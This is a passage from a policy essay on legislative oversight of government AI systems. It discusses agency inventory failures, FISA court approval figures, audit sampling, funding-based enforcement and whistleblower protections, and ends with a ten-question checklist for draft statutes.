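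The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published an AI strategy on time, but it had not updated its policies and could not show that anyone had assessed whether eight uses that the auditors selected were high-impact. It agreed to fix the problems, with some of the work due by the end of 2026.

The figure of 82 may be too low, because the department relied on staff to report their own AI tools once a year. Other agencies had similar problems. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021 but complied with the inventory law only in spring 2026, according to FedScoop's account of a Government Accountability Office report. Another inspector general found that Veterans Affairs had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, FedScoop reports.

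These are civilian cases, and the Pentagon has more experience testing dangerous equipment. But fewer outsiders can examine its secret systems, so a similar failure there could last longer.

### Telling review from ritual

Officials who approve every file may be careless, or applicants may have learned to submit only good ones. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance has faced this question for decades, and its published figures show that the answer depends heavily on what people count.

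In 2025 the government submitted 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

| Outcome | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The department's own count starts from the 254 final applications, of which 250 were for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified the orders in eight, or about 3%. Those numbers alone would probably make the court look like a rubber stamp.

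The counts differ because the government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court can then raise concerns, and the government can revise or withdraw the draft. The larger count includes these changes, as well as applications the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* has provided such figures for every year since 2015, when Congress began requiring their publication.

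The figures are good evidence that someone reads the drafts and sends many of them back. They don't show how much the changes mattered, because a corrected date could count the same as a surveillance order cut to half its length. They also leave out any weak applications that officials never submitted because they expected a refusal.

Above all, they can't show whether the applications were accurate. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that his staff had compared 25 surveillance applications with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of them. The department later judged that only a few of the errors were material. Still, a court that depends on the applicant for its facts can question an application closely and miss the errors in it.

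An AI statute should therefore require a count of files from the first draft and a record of each change, withdrawal and refusal, with a short reason. The yearly lists that Congress already requires for autonomous weapons leave out these details, so a weapon that reviewers sent back three times would look the same as one they approved in an afternoon.

Reviewers who knew that Congress was counting changes could ask for trivial ones. A more direct check is to give them some files with deliberate flaws, such as a test report that doesn't support the claimed error rate. If reviewers catch all 10 planted flaws, an auditor can be 95% confident only that they miss less than about 26% of such flaws. Catching 30 out of 30 would lower that limit to about 10%. The planted files would take up reviewers' time, but counting approvals can't measure how many flaws reviewers miss.

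### Enforcement without the courts

Courts will seldom enforce these rules, so enforcement has to depend mostly on other tools. People harmed by a secret system may never learn that it exists, and the government can resist producing classified evidence. Executive rules also usually exclude lawsuits. NSPM-11, for example, creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government.

Control of money is the strongest means of enforcement. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Guantánamo detainees in exchange for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. An appropriations act barred spending on transfers that broke the notice rule. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken both that act and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has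 not made available.

The Pentagon maintained that the transfer was lawful, and no official is known to have been punished. But the spending ban let an auditor outside the executive branch issue a public legal conclusion without waiting for a lawsuit. It may also make finance officers more careful, because they can face discipline or prosecution for knowingly making a forbidden payment.

Approvals can also expire by default, so that an official who wants to keep using a system has to renew its approval. M-25-21 uses this method when it requires agencies to "safely discontinue use" of AI that doesn't comply. The method fails if nobody knows which systems the rule covers, as at the Department of Agriculture. Switching off a system in the middle of an operation could also be dangerous, so the statute should require a warning 60 days before expiry and allow one short extension.

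Both tools depend on records. An agency should keep one register of approvals, refusals, waivers and exemptions, with copies outside the office that made each decision. In the Iran-Contra affair, one official destroyed the only copy of a finding. Purchasing records can help keep the register complete. The Department of Agriculture plans to attach an AI checklist to every technology purchase, which should catch more AI use than asking staff to report their own once a year. Free tools and updates that add AI to existing software would still need a separate check.

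Inspectors general should audit a random sample of exempted systems as well as approved ones. If officials had exempted 200 systems and 10 of those decisions were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a sample of 50 about a 95% chance. Auditors who choose files by judgement, as the Agriculture inspectors did with their eight, may find problems faster but can't estimate how common those problems are.

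Staff can report problems that an audit misses. The 2024 framework told agencies to protect operators and other personnel who reported unsafe or prohibited uses, but only if they reported through "the appropriate agency channels". A statute should also protect reports to inspectors general and the relevant committees, and cover contractors' engineers. It should bar agencies from revoking a person's security clearance in retaliation, since losing a clearance can end a career in this field.

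The last tool is personal accountability. González asks what penalties military personnel would face for breaking the new laws, and doubts the laws would mean much if the penalty were a reprimand. Neither S. 4113 nor the Coons-Reed bill sets a penalty. Penalties should apply to acts within an official's control, such as deploying a system without a signature, knowingly certifying a false test result or destroying a record. If officials risked prison whenever an approved system failed, they would approve almost nothing. Losing the authority to sign is a more sensible consequence for poor judgement.

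### A checklist for a draft

A "no" to any of these questions points to a gap in the draft.

1. Could an auditor tell which systems the rule covers without having to estimate how dangerous they are?
2. Does a significant change in a system's use, output or error rate require a new approval?
3. Must the justification name the rejected alternatives and state its limits in numbers?
4. Does at least one signatory have independent evidence and no stake in the programme?
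5. Do the committees receive the test results before deployment, and can their staff read them?
6. Does each waiver cover one named system, end on a fixed date and need new evidence for renewal?
7. Must someone write down and keep every decision that a system is exempt?
8. Would an equally strict rule apply if another agency ran the system?
9. Does the permission or the money stop automatically if nobody signs?
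10. Could someone outside the agency discover a breach and make it public or stop the spending?
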